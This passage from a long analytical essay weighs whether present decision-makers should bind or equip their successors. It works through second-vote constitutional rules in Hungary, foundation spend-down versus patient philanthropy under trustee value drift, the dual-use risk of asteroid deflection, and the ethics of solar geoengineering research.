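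Requiring a second vote after an election works best when one election's result has little bearing on the next. Suppose a party hostile to democracy has a 1 in 10 chance of a landslide at each election. The chance of two in a row is then 1 in 100. But if the party can use its first victory to rewrite the electoral law and take over the public broadcaster, it might raise its chance of a second to 1 in 2, and the risk becomes 1 in 20. The requirement reduces the chances of a reform with lasting support much less. If the reform has a 9 in 10 chance at each election, it has an 81 per cent chance of passing both votes, though it passes one parliamentary term later.

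The last two rows of the table differ only in the final column, and only if the ruling party defies the courts. Counting votes in parliament does not show whether a party has made itself hard to remove or the people have changed their minds. A constitution can distinguish the two only by giving a say to someone the ruling party does not control. Bakó proposes in the same Verfassungsblog article that voters approve electoral laws in a referendum, and that a share of local governments approve any transfer of their powers to the centre. If the electoral system stays as it is, she would also raise the threshold for rules on the Constitutional Court, for example to four-fifths. A threshold that high lets a small minority block changes to bad rules as well as good ones.

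Tisza says it will make the electoral system more proportional, so that a single party is less likely to win two-thirds of the seats. Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the government also published a bill on how to draft a new constitution. Magyar wants one that parliament cannot amend every time a party wins two-thirds, and the government plans to put the text to a referendum. If Hungary had already required a second vote after an election, Fidesz could not have adopted its constitution until 2014, and Tisza would have had to leave the cardinal laws in place until after the election due in 2030.

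## Foundations that spend down or leave the money to later trustees

The founder of a charitable foundation can restrict later decision-makers by arranging for it to spend all its money within a set period and then close. This leaves no money for anyone to misuse, but it also gives up investment returns and whatever later trustees might learn about where money does the most good.

### The Ford and Olin foundations

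Edsel Ford set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter, quoted by Ford and Walker in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended*, covered scientific, educational and charitable purposes, "all for the public welfare". Bequests from Edsel and his father Henry, the carmaker, later made it the world's largest foundation. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became its president in 1943. He appointed the committee that wrote the foundation's mission and helped recruit trustees from outside the family.

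In December 1976 Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board. He complained in his letter that the foundation was "a creature of capitalism" but did little to acknowledge it. According to Stars and Stripes (1977), he also thought it was spreading itself too thin by working on as many problems as before with half the income. The remark about capitalism drew most of the attention. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* recounts that many conservative donors concluded that a foundation would sooner or later turn against its founder's beliefs.

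The Ford case is weaker evidence for that than they thought. Fleishman (2018) argues in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* that the trustees could not have departed from the founders' intentions, because the founders had never stated any specific ones. In 1973 Henry Ford II blamed himself for losing control of the foundation by enlarging its board. In 2015 Darren Walker, the foundation's president, cited the "creature of capitalism" letter in support of its work on inequality, which he presented as a way of improving capitalism. Without a clear statement of what the founders wanted, it is hard to tell how far the trustees' values differed from theirs.

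John M. Olin, who made a fortune in chemicals and ammunition, wanted his foundation to defend free enterprise and limited government. Its executive director, James Piereson, explains in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down* that Olin concluded from the resignation that if the Ford Foundation could drift with a family member on its board, his own could certainly do so after his death. He told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes. Sommerfeld (2001), in *'National Review': Sunset for Olin Fund*, notes that Olin never wrote a formal closing clause.

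Olin therefore relied on choosing his successors. Most of the trustees were business associates about a generation younger than he was, and they were free to decide which grants to make and exactly when to stop. They needed that freedom because half of Olin's estate went first to his wife when he died in 1982, and they could not plan to close while she was alive. When she died in 1993, the foundation received another $100 million. The board then agreed to spend everything within 10 to 15 years, and the foundation ended its grantmaking in 2005. In its later years it spent about $20 million a year, roughly 20 per cent of its assets, when the law required only 5 per cent.

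Closing had disadvantages. Piereson writes that the trustees became reluctant to start programmes that might take five or ten years to mature, found it hard to keep valued staff, and were constantly tempted to make large grants simply to get rid of the money.

The foundation kept to Olin's aims until the end, and even Fleishman, who defends perpetual foundations, praises its results. How much the closing date contributed is harder to judge. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*, the foundation earned 12 to 18 per cent a year during a long stock market boom, which let it spend heavily for longer. Olin had other reasons for closing it, including a wish to affect the debates of his own time and a fear of tighter government regulation.

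### Other reasons to close, and a reason not to

Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that the Gates Foundation would spend more than $200 billion over the next two decades and close on 31 December 2045. Its original charter had it closing several decades after its founders' deaths. Gates wrote that too many problems were urgent for him to hold on to the money, that the foundation could reach its goals sooner than he had thought, and that its partners would have more certainty. Briefly's *Bill Gates says he's closing his foundation in 2045* quotes him as saying that a foundation meant to last forever would have to limit its spending to about $6 billion a year instead of $9 billion.

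Gates did not say he feared that later trustees would abandon his aims, and his reasons would apply even if they fully shared those aims. A larger endowment in 2060 can't help a child who dies of malaria in 2030. Gates was also able to move the date despite the clause in the charter because he was still in charge.

*Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) examines when a founder should fix a foundation's lifespan. If later boards share the founder's aims and nobody else reacts to the rule, letting those boards decide when to close is never worse than fixing a date in advance. A closing date can be worthwhile if trustees would keep a useless foundation going for the sake of their jobs or prestige. Trustees can have that motive even if their views about charity never change.

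A promise never to close can also be worthwhile. Suppose a foundation has a 4 in 5 chance of remaining useful. Its manager can put effort e into building up its expertise, which the manager counts as a personal loss of e²/2. If the foundation continues, the effort is worth 20e, half of which goes to the manager, perhaps as reputation. The manager chooses an effort of 10 if sure the foundation will continue, but only 8 if they expect the board to close it should it stop being useful.

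After subtracting the burden on the manager, the effort is worth 200 - 50 = 150 with the promise and 0.8 × 160 - 32 = 96 without it, so the promise adds 54. If running the foundation in the bad case loses 240 before counting the manager's contribution, the expected loss from keeping the promise is 0.2 × 240 = 48. This is less than 54, so the founder should make the promise. The board has the right aims and judges the circumstances correctly, but its freedom to close the foundation does harm because the manager works less hard in response.

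### The case for waiting

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of "patient philanthropy", investing money now to give more later. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents his argument that the fund grows and that later donors will know more about how to use it. Benjamin Franklin tried something similar when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be spent after 200 years. By 1990, Boston's fund held $5 million and Philadelphia's $2.3 million.

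Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard formula for how quickly to spend a fund that has no other contributors. The best share to spend each year is

r - (r - δ)/γ,

where r is the yearly return, δ is the discount rate, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When γ is 1, the share is simply δ.

A donor who cares equally about people in every century may still discount future spending, because the money might never help future people. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists human extinction, confiscation and value drift among the reasons. If the discount rate would be 1 per cent without drift, a 2 per cent chance each year that trustees turn to projects the donor would consider worthless raises it to about 3 per cent. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of good (γ = 1), the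 donor should then spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year instead of 1 per cent.

The same essay estimates drift among individuals at roughly 10 per cent a year, mainly from surveys of people committed to effective giving. For institutions designed to last, it quotes Trammell's "very tentative" figure of 0.5 per cent a year for drift and confiscation combined. At 10 per cent a year, about 35 per cent of commitments would survive a decade, compared with 95 per cent at 0.5 per cent a year. Neither figure is reliable, because some individuals may have kept giving but stopped reporting it, and institutions that failed early may have left fewer records.

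Other donors also affect when a foundation spends. Trammell found that when funders of the same cause differ in patience, the less patient ones may pay for everything at first while the more patient ones invest. A legal minimum rate of spending can then be nearly as bad for a small, patient funder, judged by its own aims, as losing the whole fund.

### How much drift cancels the gain

Suppose a donor can spend a sum now or leave it to trustees who will spend it all after T years. The fund earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. Research over the next ten years will make each dollar do 1.5 times as much good, and nothing more will be learned after that. Each year there is a chance x that the trustees permanently divert the fund to purposes worth nothing to the donor. For T of ten or more, waiting multiplies the value of the gift by

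1.05ᵀ × 1.5 × (1 - x)ᵀ.

Waiting is better than spending now as long as this is above 1. The table gives the yearly chance of diversion at which waiting and spending now are equally good. The middle column assumes that good opportunities also become 3 per cent less effective each year, perhaps because other donors take the best ones. The last column instead assumes that diverted money does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good.

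| Years of waiting | Diverted money is worthless | Worthless, and opportunities decline | Diverted money does equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| 25 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Waiting is worse than giving now in every case at the 10 per cent chance of drift estimated for individuals, and better in every case at the 0.5 per cent estimated for institutions, though only just in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Trustees who oppose the donor also benefit from a century of investment returns and better knowledge. Adding drift to the discount rate misses this, because discounting can shrink the value of a future gift towards zero but cannot make it negative. A donor like Olin, who feared that his money would support his opponents, has to use the last column.

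Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, made a similar calculation for a gift delayed by ten years. It multiplied the expected financial return by the chance that the fund and its values survive and by the change in how much good each dollar does. For donors concerned with the very long term, it estimated that waiting would do nine times as much good on average, with a 90 per cent range of 0.1 to almost 40 times. The high average came mainly from experts' guesses about future learning. For donors who want to help people alive today, the average was 2.1 times, and waiting was better only half the time.

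Founders Pledge thought a well-designed fund could avoid most value drift, for example if the law required it to give to charity. That requirement would stop trustees from keeping the money, but it would not have reassured Olin, since the Ford Foundation's grants were charitable too.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people who receive money now could invest it themselves. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits overrules them. Founders Pledge notes that most people probably give less weight to future benefits simply because they are in the future. A donor who wants to help later generations equally might therefore invest money that today's recipients would spend. But the decision then rests on the donor's values, and the people who go without help today have no say in it.

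### When trustees can pass the decision on again

In the cases so far, the donor set the spending date in advance. Trustees without a date can also postpone the decision, and they will judge by their own standards whether to do so.

Suppose four generations of trustees control a fund for a single, irreversible gift. Each of the first three can choose the gift or leave the choice to the next generation, and the fourth must choose. Each generation knows more than the last, which adds 5 to the value of the gift. Values also shift by one step each generation. A gift chosen by people whose values are one step away is worth 2 less, and the loss grows with the square of the distance, to 8 at two steps and 18 at three.

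| Who decides | Value to generation 1 | Value to generation 2 | Value to generation 3 | Value to generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 5 | 3 | -3 | -13 |
| Generation 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Generation 3 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Generation 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 20 |

The first generation would like the second to decide. But the third would pass the decision to the fourth, because it gets 18 if the fourth decides and 15 if it decides itself. The second can foresee this and will also pass the decision on, because it gets 12 if the fourth decides and 10 if it decides itself. So if the first generation waits, the fourth will decide and the first will get 2. The first does better to decide at once and get 5.

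All four generations would be better off if the second or third made the gift. The first makes it too early only because it cannot stop its successors from waiting too long. Payments between generations could solve the problem by rewarding early trustees for their patience and taxing later ones, but later trustees are not there to agree to them. A simpler solution is a closing date, which lets the first generation require the second to make the gift. The first then gets a payoff of 8, and every other generation also does better than if the first had made the gift itself.

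The way values change matters as much as how quickly they change. Suppose values usually stay the same, but each new generation has a 2 per cent chance of a permanent change that makes its choice worth 100 less to the first generation. Passing the decision on once still has an expected loss of 2, but passing it on three times has an expected loss of about 6 instead of 18. The first generation should therefore wait, because it can expect about 14 if the fourth decides.

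Small, steady drift in trustees' values can justify spending early even when a rare, large change with the same expected loss at the first handover does not. Under steady drift, each generation of trustees accepts a small further move away from its own values, and these moves add up to more than the first generation would have accepted. If the risk is instead a rare change, successors whose values have not changed will still weigh further delay as the first generation would.

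Values may also fluctuate around a stable average. A generation with unusual values then has the strongest reason to decide immediately, because its successors' values will probably be closer to the average. As a result, the people who make the irreversible decision may be those with the least typical values.

These results depend on losses growing faster than the distance between values. If each step added a loss of 2, the first generation would leave the decision to the fourth, since each delay would gain 5 and lose 2. If each step added a loss of 6, the first generation would decide at once. The model also assumes that trustees cannot restrict one another or influence how values change, although Olin did both. It further assumes that learning about the world does not change what people value.

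The most serious limitation is that the model leaves out moral progress. It counts every generation's values as equally valid, so a later generation that corrects a mistake is recorded as having drifted. If the first generation would accept the changes as corrections, it would lose nothing from them and would gain 15 by leaving the decision to the fourth. The Ford Foundation's work on inequality will look like a correction to someone who thinks Walker understood better than Henry Ford II how to strengthen capitalism, and like the drift Olin feared to someone who thinks the opposite.

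## Building the means to deflect asteroids

A founder who distrusts later trustees can decline to leave them any money. People deciding whether to develop a new technology face a similar choice. Later holders may use it for the opposite of its purpose, but without it, a disaster may arrive that nobody can stop.

In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Stevenson, in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, quotes their warning that this ability could become a "category of danger that dwarfs that posed by the objects themselves". Sagan illustrated the danger with a parable from ancient Sicily, which Morrison recounts in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*. The people of Camarina drained a marsh to improve public health, and their enemies then attacked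 across the dry ground and wiped them out.

### Sagan and Ostro's argument

The two astronomers gave their figures in a longer article the same year, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture for a time and probably kill more than a billion people. They expected such an impact about once in 500,000 years, which makes the chance in any one century about 1 in 5,000. If each impact killed 1.5 billion people, the long-run average would be 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million a year from tobacco at the time.

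The method most discussed at the time was to explode nuclear devices just above the asteroid's surface when it was near its closest point to the Sun, where a push changes the orbit most. A single push that changed the asteroid's speed by more than about a metre per second would break it apart, and nobody could predict exactly how it would respond. Sagan and Ostro therefore thought the only prudent way was to "herd" the asteroid with a series of smaller explosions, measuring its orbit after each one.

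A team that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer a harmless one into it. Sagan and Ostro accepted that causing a collision would be harder than preventing one, but not by orders of magnitude. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide, and only about one a century would pass close enough to be used this way. One of the best candidates was 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could redirect in 2070. But there were probably about 2,000 such asteroids, and a survey that found nearly all of them would multiply the opportunities by twenty, to about one every five years.

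Sagan and Ostro called the chance of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" than the chance of a natural impact, but they did not calculate it. As evidence, they cited Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people would need to survive. They doubted that the threat of retaliation would have restrained him if he had possessed nuclear weapons. They also worried about religious fanatics and careless technicians. They thought it unrealistic to expect the United Nations to control the technology, or to expect rival countries to use it to hold one another in check.

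They recommended looking for dangerous asteroids now and building the means to deflect one only after finding it. A survey would probably give decades or centuries of warning, and by then the technology would be cheaper and safer. Waiting doesn't change the asteroids, whereas research into cooling the planet might weaken current efforts to cut emissions.

### Weighing need against misuse

Let p be the chance that a natural object will need deflecting in the next century, and B the harm that deflection would avert. Let q be the chance that someone will use the technology to cause an impact, and H the harm from that. On this simple view, building the technology now is worth

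pB - qH.

With Sagan and Ostro's figures, pB is 1.5 billion divided by 5,000, or 300,000 lives a century. If a deliberate impact would kill as many people as a natural one, building is worthwhile only if q is below 1 in 5,000. If q were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from misuse would be 1.5 million lives, five times the gain.

The formula still overstates the benefit of building early, because it counts lives that a later generation could save by building after it found the threat. Let w be the chance that waiting would leave too little time. The gain from building now is then wpB. If w is 1 in 10, the gain falls to 30,000 lives a century, and q has to be below 1 in 50,000.

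The chance that deflection will be needed may also be lower than Sagan and Ostro thought. An article in Scientific American, written before 2020, argued against keeping nuclear devices ready for asteroids. It estimated that once surveys had found 98 per cent of the large objects near Earth, one of the remaining 80 would hit only about once in five million years, or a chance of 1 in 50,000 per century. The table shows the chance of misuse per century above which building now does more harm than good.

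| Chance of need per century | If waiting would always be too late | If waiting would be too late one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

A survey that finds no large asteroid on a collision course moves the decision from the top row to the bottom row. It also gives a would-be attacker a longer list of asteroids to choose from. Both effects weaken the case for building a deflection system before a threat appears.

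### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that Sagan and Ostro greatly overstated the risk of misuse. A large asteroid would devastate the attacker's friends along with its enemies and destroy territory the attacker might want to capture, and it could ruin the attacker's own climate and harvests. Suitable objects are rare, and each can be used only once. The defender would probably know about the object already and could see it coming. Even the fastest known asteroids would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. The political dispute behind the attack might be over before the asteroid arrived, so the threat would be of little use in negotiations.

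Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is also much harder than deflecting one. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison 2005) explains that the Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so changing an asteroid's arrival time by eight minutes is enough to turn a hit into a miss. A defender can make the asteroid early or late and does no harm by pushing too hard, but an attacker has to bring it to the right place within a window of a few minutes, perhaps years after the last push. If the defender then pushes it away, the attacker has to start again.

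Most actors that could do all this have easier ways to kill people. Founders Pledge quotes a 2002 study by the research institute RAND, which concluded that asteroids might be "of only academic interest" to countries with nuclear arsenals. For a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible, a contagious biological weapon would be far cheaper. An asteroid attack by someone who would otherwise have released a pathogen should therefore count for little in q.

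The RAND study found that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find asteroids with the force of a nuclear weapon, from tens of kilotons to many megatons. Scarcity therefore protects people only from attacks with large asteroids. But a nuclear-armed state can do the same damage as a small asteroid much sooner with a missile.

An attack might also be harder to notice than Founders Pledge suggests. In Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, the astronomer Caleb Scharf points out that surveys concentrate on finding new objects and do not recheck whether the roughly 30,000 already catalogued have changed course. Scharf adds that companies may one day move asteroids to mine them, which would make accidents and deliberate misuse easier. A defender can push an asteroid away again only if someone other than the attacker has the technology, so this protection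 is weakest when one country has a monopoly.

The argument that asteroids have little military use is weakest when applied to the people Sagan and Ostro feared most. Founders Pledge concedes that armed forces have sometimes developed weapons with no clear use, such as the Soviet Union's strategic biological weapons, and that a few groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted something close to universal destruction. It answers that such groups could not move an asteroid and would have simpler options if they could. That is persuasive for a cult, but less so for a dictator who already controls rockets and nuclear weapons. Sagan and Ostro knew of no way, other than redirecting an asteroid, for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy civilisation.

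Founders Pledge thinks asteroid weapons are unlikely but gives no probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per century that someone tries to build and use one, a 1 in 10 chance that they can aim it, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody stops it on the way. The chance of a deliberate impact is then 1 in 100,000 per century. These figures are invented, but they show how much the other quantities matter. With these figures, building now is worthwhile in three of the four cases in the table, but it is still a mistake in the fourth, where the survey is nearly complete and there would usually be time to build later. Someone can therefore accept most of the reply to Sagan and Ostro and still agree with their advice to wait.

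The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view of the risks in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks people are extremely unlikely to cause an asteroid impact, by accident or on purpose, but says this may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact. Both can be true because the natural risk is so small. Ord also suggests that nuclear explosions might be among the best methods to develop, because they can knock an asteroid off course but are too crude to aim it at a particular country. This imprecision would make the method less useful to a state with a specific enemy, but would do less to stop someone who did not mind where the asteroid fell, especially if engineers learned to correct its course with repeated explosions, as Sagan and Ostro proposed.

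### DART and Hera

Nobody had tried to deflect an asteroid when Sagan and Ostro wrote. On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. NASA's minimum goal was to shorten the time each orbit takes by 73 seconds, and the impact shortened it by about 33 minutes. Stevenson writes that scientists had expected the collision alone to shorten it by about seven minutes. Debris flying off the surface gave Dimorphos a further push.

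The pair was a safe target because Didymos's gravity holds Dimorphos, so the impact could not knock it towards Earth. In March 2026, researchers reported that DART had also slightly changed the pair's orbit around the Sun. According to *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard*, their speed changed by 11.7 microns per second. SciTechDaily's *NASA's DART Impact Actually Changed an Asteroid System's Orbit Around the Sun* (2026) describes this as the first time a spacecraft has measurably altered a natural object's orbit around the Sun.

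The change amounts to 0.15 seconds in an orbit of 770 days. At that rate, altering an arrival time by eight minutes would take 3,200 orbits, or about 6,700 years. But Didymos has most of the pair's mass. If the two asteroids are equally dense, the same blow to a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos would produce that eight-minute shift in only about 60 years. A single spacecraft like DART could therefore protect the Earth from a small asteroid found early enough, but could do almost nothing about one 1.5 kilometres wide. It would be just as weak when used as a weapon, except on an object that was already going to pass very close to the Earth. The power that Sagan and Ostro worried about would still require nuclear explosives or a great many impacts.

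DART also supports the view that aiming is hard. Getting 33 minutes instead of seven is welcome in defence, but an attacker who made an error of that kind would miss. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft is now gathering data to explain the result. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes the first findings, which the Hera team presented on 25 November 2026. DART left a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos and set the asteroid tumbling. Hundreds of boulders a few metres wide now orbit the pair. Any spacecraft sent to give such an asteroid a second, corrective push would have to allow for the tumbling and the boulders.

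Hera is due to approach within about eight miles of the asteroids in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, according to Popular Science's *NASA spacecraft created stadium-sized crater after slamming into asteroid* (2026). Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) explains that Hera will measure Dimorphos's mass to help researchers work out how much momentum DART transferred and predict how other asteroids would respond. Defenders need this information to choose how hard to push an asteroid. It would also help an attacker aim one, so Hera's findings contribute more directly to the ability to redirect asteroids than a catalogue of orbits does.

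### Searching first and building later

The warning system was tested by the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in late 2024 and calculated might hit the Earth in 2032. On 27 January 2025 the estimated chance passed 1 per cent. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning about an asteroid, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent and fell to zero within months. A 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon remained until February 2026, when observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* (2026). The asteroid is about 61 metres wide and cannot hit either body for at least a century,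 according to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026).

This alarm required only more observation. Even at the height of the alarm, the asteroid had about a 97 per cent chance of missing. Sagan and Ostro had predicted that a thorough survey would find thousands of near misses before it found a real threat, and that frightened voters might demand defences against dangers that did not exist. A ready deflection system would have made it easier to act on a 3 per cent chance, and pushing an asteroid that is going to miss carries its own risk.

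But the alarm also came only about eight years before the possible impact, far less than the decades that Sagan and Ostro counted on. From the spring of 2025, no telescope except Webb could see the asteroid. If the chance of hitting the Earth had stuck at a few per cent, governments might have had to start building before they knew whether they needed to. Waiting is safe only if

warning time > time to build and reach the asteroid + time for the push to take effect.

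A blow like DART's might need about four years to make an object as small as 2024 YR4 miss Earth, on the same rough calculation as before and assuming that the asteroid held together. Eight years' warning would leave four to build and launch the spacecraft. That is not much time, but a small asteroid does only local damage. Morrison suggests that if one the size of the object that exploded over Siberia in 1908 were heading for the same thinly populated region, governments would probably evacuate the residents and let it fall.

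Deflecting a large asteroid takes a much stronger push or a much longer warning than deflecting a small one. With a long warning, defenders can use gentle methods, which would suit few attackers because they would have to hide their aim or avoid opposition for decades. If the warning is short, defenders need powerful methods that work quickly, and these are also the most dangerous in the wrong hands. Better telescopes therefore give defenders both more time to build a deflection system and the option of building a safer one. NASA plans to launch the Near-Earth Object Surveyor, a telescope designed to find more of these asteroids, some time after September 2027.

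Comets are the main difficulty for a policy of waiting. Those from beyond the outer planets may give only a few months' warning, and defending against them would require a powerful system on permanent standby. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, but still judged such a system too expensive and too risky. Morrison later estimated that asteroids account for at least 99 per cent of the risk in the sizes that matter most, although comets may be a larger share of the very biggest objects. If that is right, waiting gives up much less protection than Sagan and Ostro feared. Waiting also depends on later generations still being able to build spacecraft, which a major war could prevent.

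The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted to test nuclear defences against asteroids, disagreed with Sagan about almost everything to do with nuclear weapons. But Morrison, who worked with both men's ideas in the 1990s, reports that they agreed that an asteroid survey should come first. A survey is useful whether or not anyone later decides to build a deflection system, and it harms no one unless someone can move the asteroids it finds.

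There are several steps between a survey and a fleet of armed rockets. Space agencies can test methods on asteroids that cannot reach the Earth, as NASA did with DART. They can publish the planned path of every deflection, which Founders Pledge suggests as one possible rule. They can also regularly recheck the orbits of catalogued asteroids so that they would notice any unexplained change. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has proposed that only a consortium of leading states should carry out deflections.

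Shared control would also help with a danger that exists even when nobody intends harm. Suppose an asteroid is heading for one country, and a spacecraft slowly pushes it so that the predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface until the asteroid would miss entirely. Morrison notes that this point may cross several other countries on the way. If the engine fails while the point is over one of them, the asteroid will hit people who were not in danger before. Those countries have good reason to want a say before the push begins, even if they fully trust the motives of whoever controls the spacecraft.

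## Solar geoengineering research as an option for future governments

Unlike research on deflecting asteroids, research on cooling the planet might worsen the danger it is meant to reduce, because people who expect a remedy may do less to prevent warming.

The most discussed method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray sulphur compounds high into the atmosphere. The compounds would form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight, as the droplets from a large volcanic eruption do. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so governments would have to keep replacing them for decades or longer. The carbon dioxide would remain in the air and keep making the oceans more acidic. If a war or a political quarrel stopped the flights, the warming they had masked would return quickly. In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil*, Gardiner (2010)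 writes that such a scheme might mask 2 to 6 degrees of warming, and that its sudden return would probably be worse than never having intervened.

### The argument for "arming the future"

Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, revived interest in solar geoengineering in 2006. He thought cutting emissions was by far the best policy but saw little reason to expect governments to do it. People who share his view argue that a later generation may have to choose between geoengineering and catastrophe, and will be able to choose geoengineering only if research starts now. Gardiner named this the "arm the future" argument.

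The philosopher Gregor Betz analysed the argument to find out which objections really damage it, an aim he states in *The case for climate engineering research* (2011). *The Detailed Structure of the Sub-debates*, a chapter he wrote with Sebastian Cacean in 2012, gives a full reconstruction. On this version, research into a technique should begin at once if four premises hold:

1. The technique should be ready for use at some point in the future.
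2. Starting research now will probably make it ready in time.
3. There is no better way to make it ready.
4. The side effects of the research are negligible compared with the benefit of having the technique ready.

The first premise needs its own argument. Future decision-makers may find that forgoing solar geoengineering could be catastrophic, that the worst outcome of using it is clearly less bad, and that nobody can give reliable probabilities. In that case, they should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which is to use it. Since they may need it, it should be ready, unless there are weightier moral reasons against having it ready.

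Some critics object that injections might make even the worst climate disasters worse. Betz and Cacean point out that this objection defeats the argument only if the possibility is certain to remain, and more research might rule it out.

A larger difficulty is that the argument is only about a later government that might use the technique when catastrophe threatens. Once the technique is finished, a government could also use it when no catastrophe threatens, and the clause about weightier moral reasons has to cover those cases too.

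### An option supplied by the people causing the problem

Gardiner observes that the argument is framed around what "we" may have to choose, although one generation would do the research and another would probably face the emergency. The first generation would also have caused that emergency by failing to cut emissions. Someone who endangers other people through a moral failure usually owes them more than a dangerous way out. Gardiner suggests that people today might owe later generations a large compensation fund or help for climate refugees, or might have to take on some of the risks themselves.

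He also lists other ways to prepare, such as a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap or a reserve of solar panels for rapid installation. To show what is wrong with preparing for a disaster one could still prevent, he imagines a family that expects climate chaos and so takes the children out of school, builds a fortified camp and trains for combat. The family would be evading its responsibility to help prevent the chaos, even though fighting might be better than starving if it came.

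These objections show that people today owe their successors more than research, but not that research would leave those successors worse off, unless it replaces something better. Gardiner suspects that it would. Unlike Olin, who distrusted the trustees who would come after him, Gardiner distrusts the generation that is choosing now. He argues that rich countries benefit from emissions while later generations bear most of the harm, so people in those countries are tempted to accept weak arguments for doing little.

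### How the option can harm people before anyone uses it

Gardiner's most damaging objection to the fourth premise is that research may encourage governments to delay cutting emissions, and so help bring about the emergency. *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks* (Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz, 2013) models how this could happen even if everyone behaves sensibly.

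In the model, the present generation decides whether to develop the technology and how much to cut emissions. The next generation then learns how strongly the climate responds to carbon and decides how much cooling to use. In one set of figures from the paper, the climate has a 1 in 10 chance of being highly sensitive. If nobody acts, warming does 100 units of harm in an ordinary climate and 400 in a sensitive one. Preventing the whole expected rise in carbon would place a burden of 100 units on the present generation. Cooling the planet enough to offset the whole rise would do 115 units of harm through side effects such as changes in rainfall. Harm from side effects is proportional to the amount of cooling, while harm from warming grows with the square of the warming, and the burden of emission cuts grows with the square of the cuts. This example assumes that the research is free and the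 present generation counts harm to the next one in full.

| | Burden of cutting emissions now | Expected harm to the next generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research, emissions cut by 57% | 31.9 | 24.6 | 56.5 |
| Research, emissions still cut by 57% | 31.9 | 21.2 | 53.1 |
| Research, emissions cut by 50% | 25.4 | 27.0 | 52.4 |

Without the technology, the total is lowest when the present generation cuts emissions by 57 per cent. If that generation developed the technology and made the same cuts, the next generation would be 3.4 units better off. But with the technology, the total is lowest at cuts of 50 per cent, which leave the next generation 2.4 units worse off than if nobody had done the research. The present generation therefore receives more than the whole gain. The next generation benefits only if the cuts stay above about 53 per cent.

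Goeschl and colleagues see the smaller cuts as an efficient adjustment because total harm falls. Gardiner could agree that it does and still object that one generation has passed its burden to another.

The simple rule for option value assumed that if the successor does not use an option, the default happens. Here the default changes once people believe the option will exist, even if the technology never works. If the present generation cut emissions by only 50 per cent in the hope of a remedy, and the research then failed, the expected harm to the next generation would be 32.0 instead of 24.6.

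The effect is smaller if emission cuts have little room to fall. Hamilton (2013) reports Gardiner's suggestion that, after the Copenhagen climate summit failed in 2009, the prospects for large cuts were already too poor for a substitute to make them worse. If politics keeps the cuts at 30 per cent whatever happens, the technology reduces the expected harm to the next generation from 63.7 to 49.9, and that generation still gains unless the cuts fall below about 18 per cent. The case for research is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that current policy is bad and that research will not make it much worse.

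### Evidence on whether people reduce their efforts

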